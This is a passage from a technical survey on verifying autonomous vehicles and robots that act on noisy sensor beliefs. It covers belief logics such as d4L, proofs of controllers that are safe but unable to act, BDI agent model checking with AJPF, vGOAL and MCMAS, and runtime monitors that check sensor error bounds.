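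The placement of the choice operator ∪ determines what the agent learns. L(γ₁ ∪ γ₂) means that the agent learns that one or the other happened, while L(γ₁) ∪ L(γ₂) means that it learns which one. *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project poster by Platzer and Martins, summarises the difference: "Learning about two possibilities is different than two possibilities for learning!" For example, if a car's sensor detects an oncoming vehicle that may be slow or fast, the car learns only that the vehicle is one or the other under L(γ₁ ∪ γ₂), but learns which under L(γ₁) ∪ L(γ₂).

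| After the car learns | It believes "slow" | It believes "fast" | It believes "slow or fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(slow ∪ fast) | No | No | Yes |
| L(slow) ∪ L(fast) | In some runs | In all the others | Yes |

If the sensor cannot measure speed, the second program gives the modelled car information that the real car will not have. Every run of the model then contains a definite belief about speed, so a controller can be proved safe even if it does nothing sensible without one.

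The same difference invalidates one of dL's ordinary rules. To show that some run of α ∪ β leads to φ, it is normally enough to show this for α or for β. Suppose a pilot learns that either someone has checked that the altitude is high or nobody has checked anything. The first alternative alone would make the pilot believe that the altitude is high. But the second doesn't rule out worlds where the altitude is low, so the pilot doesn't believe it is high. d4L therefore requires proof that a belief follows from each alternative. One alternative is enough only to show that some run leaves the agent considering a statement *possible*.

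The rule for learned tests is also cautious. Because a test can remove the worlds that made something possible, the rule discards everything the proof has recorded about what the agent considers possible. For example, a pilot who thinks the aircraft may be at 500 feet and learns that it is below 5,000 still thinks it may be at 500, but the rule discards that fact. The paper proves that its rules are sound, but does not claim that they can prove everything that is true.

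### The altimeter proof

In the main example, Martins and colleagues let ε be the limit on the altimeter's error and T the longest time between two decisions. The aircraft descends at 1,000 feet per second, so in these units it loses less than T in one cycle. Each cycle has three parts:

- **Observe:** L(altₐ := ∗; ?(altₐ − alt < ε))
- **Choose:** (?B(altₐ − T − ε > 0); v := −1) ∪ (?P(altₐ − T − ε ≤ 0); v := 1)
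- **Fly:** t := 0; alt′ = v, t′ = 1 & t < T

The aircraft descends if it believes that the perceived altitude, minus the height lost in a cycle and the worst error, is still above zero. It climbs if it considers it possible that this is not so. The two tests are exact opposites, so one of them always passes. The authors prove

alt > 0 ∧ T > 0 → [(Observe; Choose; Fly)∗] alt > 0

The noise condition limits how far the perceived altitude can be above the true altitude, which is the dangerous direction. An earlier example in the same paper reverses the inequality, to alt − altₐ < ε, and does not reset the aircraft's beliefs first. An aircraft at 500 feet that was initially certain it was at 5,000 feet would satisfy that condition, descend and crash.

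With the condition as above, the proof runs as follows:

1. The loop invariant is alt > 0 ∧ T > 0. It holds at the start and implies safety, so the engineer only has to show that one cycle preserves it.
2. After the observation, the rules discard earlier beliefs about altitude and add B(altₐ − alt < ε).
3. If the aircraft climbs, it stays above ground whatever it believes.
4. If it descends, its test has passed, so B(altₐ > T + ε) is true. In every world the true altitude is then more than altₐ − ε, and altₐ is more than T + ε. It follows that B(alt > T).
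5. The formula alt > T contains no perceived variable, so it has the same value in every world. Every model has at least one world, so alt > T is a fact.
6. The aircraft starts its descent above T and flies down for less than T seconds, so it ends above zero.

The fifth step derives a fact about the aircraft from a belief, and it depends entirely on the error bound from the second step. The rest of the proof needs only ordinary dL. The paper describes this separation as a practical advantage because engineers can reason about sensors and flight separately.

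### An aircraft that never descends

The proof is correct, but the aircraft it describes can never descend. The noise condition limits how far the perceived altitude can be above the true altitude, but not how far it can be below. After each observation, *W* contains every value of altₐ below alt + ε. At a true altitude of 30,000 feet, the aircraft therefore also considers 500 feet and any negative altitude possible. It never believes that it may descend, so it climbs in every cycle and never hits the ground.

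The proof does not show this. The rule for observations keeps only the belief about noise, which is compatible with the belief that permits descent. The fourth step is therefore sound, but it covers a situation that never arises.

The two-sided bound used elsewhere in the paper, (altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε², repairs the model, and the same six steps still prove it safe. With an error of at most 100 feet and a cycle of one second, ε = 0.1 and T = 1. The aircraft now treats every altitude within 100 feet of the true one as possible, and it descends only if all of them are above 1,100 feet. The lowest is 100 feet below the true altitude, so the true altitude must be above 1,200 feet.

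| True altitude | Lowest altitude considered possible (two-sided bound) | Descends with the two-sided bound? | Descends with the one-sided bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 feet | 1,000 feet | No | No |
| 1,200 feet | 1,100 feet | No | No |
| 1,250 feet | 1,150 feet | Yes | No |
| 30,000 feet | 29,900 feet | Yes | No |

With an exact altitude reading, an aircraft could safely descend from anywhere above 1,000 feet. The extra 200 feet come from counting the error twice, once in the range of perceived altitudes and once in the controller's margin.

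A safety proof therefore needs a companion proof that the system can act. For the altimeter, a suitable companion is

alt > T + 2ε → [Observe] B(altₐ − T − ε > 0)

This means that whenever the aircraft is above 1,200 feet, an observation leaves it believing that it may descend. The formula is valid with the two-sided bound, but with the one-sided bound it is false at every altitude above 1,200 feet, so trying to prove it would have exposed the problem at once. An engineer could also use the ⟨α⟩ operator to prove that some run takes the aircraft from 5,000 feet to below 1,000, but that check is weaker because it requires only one such run.

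### Proofs that leave out the dangerous runs

A safety proof can succeed for the wrong reason even when the controller does act. The formula [α]φ covers only runs in which every test passes, so an assumption written as a test can exclude the runs in which the controller fails. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) used KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL, to study two such errors in a model of an automated car that must stop for stationary obstacles.

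In the first model, the engineer assumes that no obstacle appears closer than the car's braking distance, which seems reasonable because no controller could avoid such an obstacle. The controller lets the car accelerate if one cycle at full acceleration would not take it past the obstacle. Suppose the car is standing one metre from an obstacle, a cycle lasts one second and full acceleration is 2 m/s². The car would travel at most one metre, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. At the assumed braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left.

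The assumption now rules out an obstacle 0.1 metres away. The model includes only runs in which the obstacle has jumped forward, and the car is safe in those runs. KeYmaera X accepted the proof, although the car would hit any obstacle that stayed where it was.

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, whenever the loop invariant holds, the permitted behaviours include an obstacle that stays put. Here that leads to a stronger invariant, that the car can always stop in time. The faulty controller does not preserve this invariant, but it is preserved by a corrected controller that adds the braking distance after the cycle to its test. In the example, the corrected controller requires 1.67 metres before the car may accelerate, so the car brakes instead.

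In the second model, the engineer also assumes that the car's planner never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this makes the car safe whatever the safety controller does. The proof is again valid, but the engineer learns nothing about the controller from it. To catch this error, the engineer can delete the controller from the model and check whether each cycle still preserves the invariant. Showing that at least one safe run exists would not catch it.

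The aircraft that never descends would have passed both checks. Its controller makes a difference, because without it an aircraft already descending would hit the ground, and the observation never deletes a run. Checks for missing runs and checks that the system can act are both necessary.

d4L models can lose runs as well. The slides by Martins and colleagues give a shorter observation, L(?(altₐ − alt < ε)), which does not first reset the aircraft's beliefs. Suppose the error bound is 100 feet, the aircraft is at 5,000 feet and 5,000 is the only altitude it considers possible. It descends to about 4,000. The next observation then removes its only world. A d4L model must have at least one world, so the run ends there, and the safety formula covers nothing the aircraft does afterwards.

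A second case is the controller with full and half rates of descent, which the paper sketches without a proof. For a cruising altitude A, its options are:

- Descend at full rate if B(altₐ − T − ε > A).
- Descend at half rate if P(altₐ − T − ε > A).
- Climb if B(altₐ − T − ε ≤ 0).

With a cruising altitude of 10,000 feet and the same error and cycle time as before, the second test passes only above 11,000 feet and the third only at 1,000 feet or below. At 5,000 feet no test passes, so the model has no runs there and a proof of safety would not cover that case. Replacing the 0 in the third test with A closes the gap, because the third test then passes exactly when the second fails.

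### Whether belief operators can be eliminated

Martins and colleagues raise the objection to their own logic that their altimeter example is simple enough to write in ordinary dL. The engineer can make altₐ an ordinary variable, replace the learning operator with altₐ := ∗; ?(altₐ − alt < ε), and remove B and P from the controller's tests. The safety formula is then a dL formula, which existing tools can handle.

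The two versions do not describe quite the same aircraft, however. In dL each run picks one perceived altitude, and the controller tests that single value. In d4L the controller tests all the values at once. With an error of 100 feet and a cycle of one second, the difference is considerable:

| Noise condition | d4L controller | dL translation |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Never descends | May descend above 1,000 feet, but is never certain to |
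| Two-sided | Descends above 1,200 feet | May descend above 1,000 feet, and is certain to above 1,200 |

The translation is closer to a real autopilot, which gets one reading at a time and sometimes gets a favorable one. The translation's safety proof also covers more, because it includes descents from just above 1,000 feet. An engineer could build a similar model in d4L by adding a variable for the instrument reading and letting the agent consider every altitude within ε of that reading possible.

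The paper gives two reasons for keeping the belief operators. The first concerns the difference between belief and possibility. In the cruising controller, the tests for full and half rate both compare the perceived altitude with 11,100 feet, and differ only in whether they use B or P. In dL, the engineer has to express that difference in the arithmetic. Belief has to allow for the worst error and possibility for the best, so the tests become "the reading is above 11,100 feet" and "the reading is above 10,900 feet". Someone who copied 11,100 into both would lose the half-rate option. The paper predicts that such mistakes will multiply when the noise is more complicated than a fixed interval. This is an argument about readability and human error, and for a single altimeter the conversion is short enough to check by hand.

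The second reason is liveness. A safety formula covers all runs, and therefore every possible sensor reading. A formula with ⟨α⟩ needs only one run, and in dL that run can contain a favourable sensor reading. At a true altitude of 1,050 feet, the aircraft "can" descend in dL because its altimeter might show 1,150, but it can't in d4L, where its belief must hold for every perceived altitude.

This objection is correct for the simple translation, but dL has other ways to state the requirement. For a single cycle, an engineer can place ⟨α⟩ inside [α] to state that after every reading, some run leads to a descent. For longer runs, KeYmaera X supports hybrid games, in which an opponent could choose each reading. If the controller tests only the reading, such a game covers the worst case without a belief operator.

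The case for d4L is therefore strongest where an agent combines several sources or learns only that one of several things happened. A translation into dL would then have to track a whole set of possibilities using ordinary variables. The authors have not published a proof of that kind, and they agree that dL can express their one complete example.

### Robust control and filtering

Control engineers have long dealt with noisy sensors without a logic of belief. In robust control, the designer treats the sensor error as a disturbance and looks for a controller that steers the system towards its target despite any disturbance up to a given size. Martins and colleagues consider this promising but argue that it hides how observations lead, through reasoning, to actions. An engineer writing a checklist for pilots with a faulty instrument needs to know which belief permits which action. For a fully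 automatic aircraft with one altimeter, this knowledge matters much less, and robust control is the simpler choice.

Several newer methods also use no belief operators. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) stays within dL and uses a distance between states to measure how well a system withstands false sensor values. In *Verse* (2026), a framework for verifying scenarios with several vehicles, a sensor returns a set of possible values, such as every distance from 10 to 12 metres.

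*Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023) is closer to d4L because it places the safety condition on the belief itself. The belief is an estimate with its uncertainty, as in a Kalman filter. It changes continuously while the robot moves, but jumps whenever a measurement arrives, so it behaves like a hybrid system. The controller keeps the belief inside a safe set. An engineer still has to show that this keeps the robot safe, as the fifth step does in the altimeter proof.

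A controller that relies on a worst-case error bound may never act even when acting would be safe, and none of these sets of possible values avoids this problem. *Bayesian Hybrid Automata* (Kröger and Fränzle, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a parked vehicle that juts into its lane. Oncoming traffic prevents the car from swerving, so it must either pass or stop. It measures the edge of the parked vehicle repeatedly, with an error of at most ε, and passes only if the measured gap exceeds a safety margin. The margin must be at least ε for safety, so the car is certain to pass only if the true gap is more than 2ε, the same double allowance as in the altimeter example. If the gap is smaller, the model allows every measurement to fall short of the margin, and the car may wait forever beside a gap it could have used.

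Modelling the error as a normal distribution does not help on its own, because such an error has no limit and any fixed margin eventually fails. Under this model, a car that decides using only its latest reading creeps forward a little after each large error, and in the long run it almost certainly hits a vehicle blocking its path.

Repeated readings of a parked vehicle together locate it ever more precisely, but both models waste this information. Kröger and Fränzle therefore add a Kalman filter to combine the readings, and let the car move only when the probability that its path is free is at least 0.9. In 3,000 simulated runs with a free path, the filtered car passed sooner and more smoothly than the unfiltered one. When the path was blocked, it almost always stopped, and its probability of a collision stayed very small. In the altimeter proof, each observation erases the aircraft's earlier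 beliefs, so the aircraft can't combine repeated readings.

The filter's advantage depends on errors being independent, as with repeated colour readings. Filtering also makes proofs harder. A mean and a variance are enough to describe the estimate for a parked vehicle, but if the other vehicle makes its own decisions, the estimate becomes a mixture of several distributions and no longer fits a fixed list of variables. Kröger and Fränzle left automatic verification of such models as an open problem.

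*Belief-Informed Hybrid Control with Almost-Sure Target-Set Convergence* (2026) starts from the opposite requirement, that the system should reach its target with probability one. It defines a measure of progress and uses the current belief about an unknown parameter to predict where each action will lead. The controller observes both the discrete and continuous parts of the state, so the method would not by itself handle a noisy altimeter.

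### Tools and later work

No released prover appears to support d4L, and no later work appears to extend its proof rules. According to Platzer's *CPS*, the US-funded project behind the logic planned to build its methods into the KeYmaera prover. *Research Projects of André Platzer* now lists the project among past projects. The slides mark the altimeter model as verified, but the published proof is a derivation on paper.

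dL itself remains in active use. The core of KeYmaera X that every proof depends on has only about 2,000 lines of code, so experts can inspect it. LS-Lab (2025) released version 5.1.2 in July 2025 with two bug fixes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the prover to part of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, and its version of dL has no belief operator.

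d4L also has no proof rules for beliefs about beliefs, so an engineer could not use it for the rescue robot that has to work out what a doctor has noticed. For a single machine, an engineer who wants a computer-checked proof today has to translate the beliefs into dL by hand, including the separate arithmetic for belief and possibility.

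## Verifying the program that takes the decisions

The altimeter proof covers a controller with two options, written as a formula. A real vehicle runs a much longer program that must also handle messages, faults and changes of plan, and this program can contain programming errors that are absent from the formula. Researchers who check such programs directly often write them as BDI agents, which keep explicit records of their beliefs, desires and intentions.

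### From a theory of intention to a running program

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. A driver may want to take both the coast road and the motorway, but once she intends to take the coast road, she stops comparing routes and starts planning where to buy fuel along the way. In the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built a logic on this distinction. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying autonomous systems* that the logic uses the KD45 axioms for belief but only K and D for desire and intention. Axiom D rules out contradictory intentions. It also rules out contradictory desires, even though people like the driver can have them.

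In a running program, beliefs and goals are stored statements, and an intention is a goal with a list of steps for achieving it. A layer of software turns sensor data into beliefs, for example by converting a stream of distances into "close enough to the vehicle in front". In each cycle, the agent adds new percepts to its beliefs, reads its messages, selects an intention, finds a plan whose conditions match its beliefs and carries out the next step.

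Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, programmed vehicles this way. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically. In plain words, two of the plans for joining are:

```
goal: join the platoon

    if NOT believed(leader has agreed):
        ask the leader for permission
        wait until believed(leader has agreed)

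    if believed(leader has agreed) and NOT believed(lane changed):
        switch speed and steering to manual
        start the lane change
        wait until believed(lane changed)
```

At first the vehicle has no agreement, so only the first plan applies. When the leader's message arrives, the second plan applies instead. Other plans switch on automatic speed control and steering, and the agent continues until it believes it has joined. Like the belief programs described earlier, this program tests what the agent believes, but it uses no probabilities. An engineer writes every plan in advance, so the agent is closer to the systems Rakow calls automatic than to those that simulate their options.

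### Checking choices instead of outcomes

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argue that the most important thing to verify about a decision-making program is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The usual safety property is G¬bad, meaning nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with GB¬bad, meaning the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The new property concerns only the agent, so verifying it doesn't require a model of the road.

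They paraphrase GB¬bad as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that describes a weaker property, G¬B(bad). A car that has no belief about whether the lane is occupied satisfies the weaker property but not the stronger one, as does a program that cannot represent the danger. An engineer can avoid this by requiring a positive belief before each action, such as "the car accelerates only if it believes that accelerating is safe".

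Dennis and colleagues wrote their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language that runs on Java, and checked them with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF runs the real program in a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. The engineer lists the percepts and messages the agent could receive. Whenever the agent acts, a stand-in for the environment delivers a random selection from this list, and AJPF explores every possible selection. If any run violates the property being checked, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.

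In AJPF, an agent believes a statement if the statement is stored among its beliefs or follows from them by the program's own rules. This avoids logical omniscience, because the agent believes only what its program can derive. But the agent can store both "lane clear" and "lane occupied" unless the programmer rules this out. The belief operator also applies only to simple statements, so an engineer can state what the car will come to believe, but not what it now believes about the future. Rakow's Belief-LTL has the reverse restriction.

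### Rescue robots, satellites and cruise control

In the first case study, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF confirmed that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. AJPF also confirmed that a robot that never sees anyone eventually believes it has visited every square.

Neither result guarantees that the robot finds a real person. Dennis and colleagues obtained that guarantee by adding three assumptions: the robot sees a person exactly when both are in the same square, it is always right about its own position, and the person stays still. An automatic theorem prover then derived that the robot finds the person. The assumption about position matters because the program records the robot's arrival in a square just before it sends the command to move there. If a wheel slipped, the robot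 would record squares as visited that it had never reached, and its program would still pass AJPF's checks.

The second case study used existing software for satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. These are some of the results, from a laptop:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
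| With no faults, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, if planning and flight succeed | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, when one thruster can break but switching lines always repairs it | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| When any of the three thrusters can break, a satellite eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
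| The lead agent never believes it has given two satellites the left-hand position | 1,563 | 11 minutes |
| If all satellites respond, the lead agent can change the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 65 minutes |

The checks exposed mistakes that simulation and hardware tests had missed. For example, the program had no plan for what to do if it learned of a newly broken thruster after aborting a manoeuvre. Fisher and colleagues describe another mistake: a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a fault could try to move to two places at once. Such mistakes depend on combinations of events that a tester might never think of, but that an exhaustive search is good at finding. However, the search soon becomes too large. Dennis and colleagues could verify full recovery only for the case where no more than one thruster could fail.

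The third case study builds on an earlier proof in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. That proof shows that cars never collide if each one accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front, and otherwise brakes. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit, obeys the driver and overtakes on the right, as British rules require. They used AJPF to confirm that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe.

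The agent receives "safe" as a percept, so AJPF does not check the calculation behind it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and both can brake at 5 m/s². The car behind may accelerate at 2 m/s² for a second before it reacts. In that second it covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s, and it then needs another 48.4 metres to stop. The car in front can stop in 40 metres, so the gap must exceed 29.4 metres. A programmer who forgot the reaction time would conclude that any gap was safe, because both cars stop in 40 metres, and AJPF would still give the same verdict.

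The reported property also covers only half of the rule from the earlier proof, so a program that never braked would satisfy the property. That proof assumes the car reacts within a fixed time, which AJPF cannot confirm because it has no clock.

### Separating decisions from timing

Vehicles in a platoon drive about 5 metres apart, so timing matters. When a vehicle wants to join in the middle, the leader first tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres, and only then sends its agreement. Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check one vehicle's decisions in an environment without clocks. They checked the timing of the whole platoon separately with Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks, and reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs.

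AJPF took around 12 hours to check the agent's decisions. One property was that a vehicle never starts its lane change if it never believes that the leader has agreed. Checking this property also rules out starting before the agreement arrives, even though the property covers only runs in which no agreement ever arrives. The simulated environment can always withhold the agreement, so if the program could start too early in some run, AJPF would also find a run with the same beginning but no agreement, and would report a violation. Uppaal took less than three seconds to check a leader and three followers. Among other things, it confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds in the model.

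A theorem combines the two results. AJPF's environment allows messages to take any length of time, so whatever is true in all its runs is also true with realistic delays. The agents contain no clocks, and Kamali and colleagues assume that the agents' computation time is negligible, so simplifying the agents doesn't change the platoon's timing. The complete system therefore has both the decision properties and the timing properties.

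The theorem applies only if no single property mixes belief with time. The method therefore cannot check a property such as "The vehicle believes within half a second that the one in front is braking", although a platoon with 5-metre gaps depends on something very similar. Kamali and colleagues also had to leave out two procedures for handling delayed messages, because AJPF could not verify any property once the program included them. A follow-up, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), adds spatial reasoning about lane changes, which the first study had assumed were safe.

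### Faster checking with vGOAL

AJPF is slow partly because it re-explores all the program's states for every property. In one comparison that Yang and Holvoet (2024) cite in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, AJPF took 9 hours to verify a property that another model checker, SPIN, verified in 65 seconds. Yang and Holvoet therefore generate a model of the agents once and pass it to fast existing checkers. They use NuSMV when an action may or may not succeed, and Storm when each outcome has a probability.

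Yang and Holvoet write their agents in vGOAL, a language in which an engineer specifies beliefs, goals, rules and safety requirements. The interpreter that chooses actions in operation also generates the model to be checked, and they proved that this model behaves exactly as the specification does. This reduces the risk of checking something other than what the vehicle runs, which is present in Kamali and colleagues' hand-built Uppaal model.

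The method was tested on three mobile robots that carry workpieces around a warehouse and must ask for permission before entering a location. With one delivery each, the robots had 1,799 possible states, and generating and checking the model took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries each, they had 45,743 states and the process took more than seven hours, nearly all of it spent generating the model.

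A shortcut splits the largest problem into eleven smaller ones: each robot alone with all its deliveries, and all three robots together with each combination of single deliveries. Checking all eleven took 25 minutes. If the shortcut finds an error, the full specification is faulty. This helps find mistakes early, but the full check is still needed because some errors may appear only over a longer sequence of deliveries.

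The safety requirements still refer to beliefs. A robot counts as safe if its stored beliefs describe a sufficiently charged battery and an acceptable location, even if its battery sensor is wrong.

### Knowledge without stored beliefs

The model checker MCMAS instead uses Moses's definition of knowledge, under which an agent's knowledge depends only on what the agent can distinguish, so the program doesn't need to store what the agent knows.

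In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues (2011) applied MCMAS to Autosub6000, a research submarine that has travelled under Antarctic ice, where it could not be rescued if it failed. They converted the engineers' design model into 27 agents, including the sea and a human observer. Another program then added 13 faults that could occur on a real mission, such as a low battery or a failure to avoid an obstacle. MCMAS checked 85 specifications in just under two hours, although the model had about 47 billion reachable states. MCMAS can handle this many states because it represents large sets of them with compact formulas, whereas AJPF visits states one at a time.

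MCMAS confirmed that when the submarine ends its mission early, the mission controller knows that at least one of five faults has occurred, but does not know that any particular one has. That is enough to justify ending the mission, but not to choose a repair. MCMAS also confirmed that when the echosounder detects an object ahead, the parts of the software that steer around obstacles always come to know that they have something to avoid.

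These results depend on which faults the model contains. If an engineer added to the model a software error that could also end the mission, the controller would no longer know that one of the original five faults had occurred, even though the controller was unchanged.

| | AJPF | vGOAL | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator means | The agent's beliefs contain the statement, or the program's rules derive it | The agent's beliefs contain the statement, or its knowledge rules derive it | The statement is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent |
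| Can the statement be false? | Yes | Yes | Not within the model |
| What the tool checks | The agent's code | A model generated from the specification the agent runs | A model converted from the engineers' design |

For the rescue robot with the slipping wheel, AJPF would find that the robot believes it is in the new square, while MCMAS, given a model in which wheels can slip, would find that the robot does not know where it is. AJPF is the better tool for finding a plan that misuses a belief, and MCMAS for checking whether the sensors could ever justify the belief.

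### A correct choice based on a false belief

A program can pass AJPF's check and still cause a disaster if its beliefs are false. On both of the 737 MAX flights that crashed, a sensor wrongly reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose down, as its rule required. Checking MCAS's choices against its beliefs would not have revealed the false reading.

Fisher and colleagues accept that this can happen and defend checking choices separately from beliefs. One reason is that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what every action will lead to. They also argue that we regard a person's behaviour as safe if the person has considered all the information available and competently made the safest decision they could. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can examine a program's choices in detail. After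 an accident, the separation also helps investigators establish whether the agent had inaccurate beliefs or knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. They treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a second question, which needs other methods.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the comparison with people sets a higher standard than the one AJPF checks. MCAS did not use all the available information, because it relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two. AJPF starts from the beliefs an agent receives, so it cannot detect that an earlier layer of software has discarded evidence. Designers can use AJPF to check part of the second question by passing both readings to the agent and verifying that it never pushes the nose down unless it believes they agree.

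None of these steps shows whether the system's beliefs are true. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) states that it is unclear how to verify that a system's own picture of its environment is correct. A safety case that includes only the AJPF result therefore doesn't cover the kind of failure that occurred on the 737 MAX, where flight-control software acted on false sensor readings.

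### Planners built on neural networks

All these methods except MCMAS need a program with stored beliefs. A planner built on a neural network turns sensor data into actions through many numerical weights. It does not store an explicit belief such as "the lane is clear", so AJPF has nothing to look up.

MCMAS's definition of knowledge still applies, because it refers only to what an agent can distinguish. An engineer could ask whether the path is clear in every situation that would give the network the same input and memory. But answering this for a camera would require a model of which scenes produce which images, and there are far too many images to check them all.

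*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) points out that a planner trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, comes with no guarantee of acting safely in a situation it has not seen. The paper replaces the learned planner with a small model checker that runs on the robot itself. The checker tests the claim that no acceptable path around an obstacle exists. If there is such a path, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the robot uses it as its plan. The method runs in real time on a low-powered device, but it assumes that obstacles stay still and that sensor errors stay within a limit, and it does not steer the robot towards a destination.

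Another option is to keep neural networks but limit what they decide. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design in which a BDI agent takes the main decisions and neural networks do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. Their example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. If an inspector asked why the rover could not go to a certain point, the agent would try out the instruction without moving and answer that the point is too close to a drum. They have not yet built the system. A BDI agent can also supervise a separate controller and stop the robot when necessary, as in the Safe-ROS architecture.

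If the rover's vision network detects an obstacle that isn't there, the agent forms a false belief and makes a decision that is correct given that belief. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that when the rover explains a detour, it could also show the operator an image of the obstacle it detected. The operator could then judge the belief as well as the decision, but only after the rover has acted.

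## Checking sensor and world assumptions during operation

The proof for the aircraft with the noisy altimeter holds only while the altimeter errs by at most 100 feet, the controller decides at least once a second and the aircraft moves as the model describes. Tumova and colleagues point out that assumptions such as a perfect model of the robot and its environment do not hold in practice. A vehicle therefore needs to detect during a journey when an assumption fails. A timer can check that the controller decides often enough, but the error bound is harder to check because the software has no true altitude to compare with the reading.

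### Comparing one reading with the next

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, build run-time monitors, programs that run alongside the controller and raise an alarm when two consecutive readings contradict the dL model that the engineer proved safe. Monitoring for collisions alone would be useless, because the alarm would come only once a crash had happened or become unavoidable.

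Their simplest monitor checks whether three things can be true together:

1. The true value was within the error bound of the first reading.
2. One cycle of the model could have taken it from there to some new value.
3. The new value is within the error bound of the second reading.

In dL, this check is an ⟨α⟩ formula because it needs only one suitable run of α. KeYmaera X reduces the formula to plain arithmetic in advance, so the vehicle only has to insert its readings.

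Suppose altitude is measured in thousands of feet and time in seconds, the altimeter errs by at most 0.1, and the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate of at most 1. Two readings taken one second apart may then differ by at most 1.2, because the true altitude can change by 1 and each reading can be off by 0.1. Readings of 5.0 and 3.9 pass, but 5.0 and 3.7 fail. A failure means that the altimeter exceeded its error bound or the aircraft exceeded its rate limit, but the check does not show which. If the monitor also uses the command to descend at a rate of 1, the second reading must be 0.8 to 1.2 lower than the first, so readings of 5.0 and 4.9 also fail.

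Mitsch and Platzer proved that, if the altimeter stays within its bound, a passed check means the loop invariant is true of the actual altitude, so the aircraft is safe now and will stay safe while it behaves as modelled. The engineer must first show that the controller keeps the invariant true for every altitude within 0.1 of the reading. Because the proof assumes the altimeter's bound, a passed check cannot show that the altimeter is accurate, although a failed check can show that something is wrong.

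### Offsets, drift and shared faults

A monitor that only compares each reading with the previous one cannot detect an altimeter that always reads 400 feet too high, because the offset cancels in the subtraction. It would also have missed the constant error in the angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air 610. The sudden jump on Ethiopian Airlines 302 would probably have failed a check on how fast the angle can change, but later readings that stayed near the false value would have passed. An alarm from such a check therefore has to persist until other evidence clears it.

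A slowly growing error can escape as well. In this example the aircraft descends at a rate of 1, but its reading falls by only 0.8 each second:

| Second | True altitude | Reading | Check on the last two readings | True altitudes that fit every reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | – | 5.9 to 6.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | Pass | 5.1 only |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | Pass | None |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Pass | None |

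After five seconds the altimeter reads 1,000 feet too high, but every pair of readings has passed the check. In general, with an error bound of Δ, the true value can drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(*n* + 1) over *n* steps without triggering an alarm.

The last column shows Mitsch and Platzer's remedy. The monitor keeps the range of true values that fit all the readings so far, moves it by the commanded motion and narrows it with each new reading. When the range is empty, as it is here after two seconds, the monitor raises an alarm. The narrower range also lets the controller work with a smaller safety margin. But the monitor still can't detect a constant offset, because it shifts every reading equally.

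The system needs a second source to detect an offset in a sensor's readings. Two altimeters that are both within 100 feet of the truth can differ by at most 200 feet, so comparing an altimeter that reads 400 feet too high with a healthy one will always reveal the fault, but an error of 150 feet may go undetected. With only two altimeters, the system also cannot determine which is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading, which is within 100 feet of the truth whenever at least two of the altimeters are.

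Redundancy fails when the sensors share a fault. If three altimeters all read 400 feet too high, comparing them won't reveal the error. On Air France 447, another Pitot probe of the same design might have iced up too. A sensor that works on a different physical principle gives better protection.

### Where the error bound of a neural network comes from

A neural network that estimates the distance to the car ahead has no guaranteed limit on its error, and nobody has fully described how fog, rain and light affect that error.

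One response is a perception contract, which lists the outputs that the network may give in each true state. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means the network's output is always on the list. Correctness means the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever listed output it receives. The altimeter's 100-foot bound is a simple example. Engineers can prove correctness, but for a neural network they have to estimate conformance from data.

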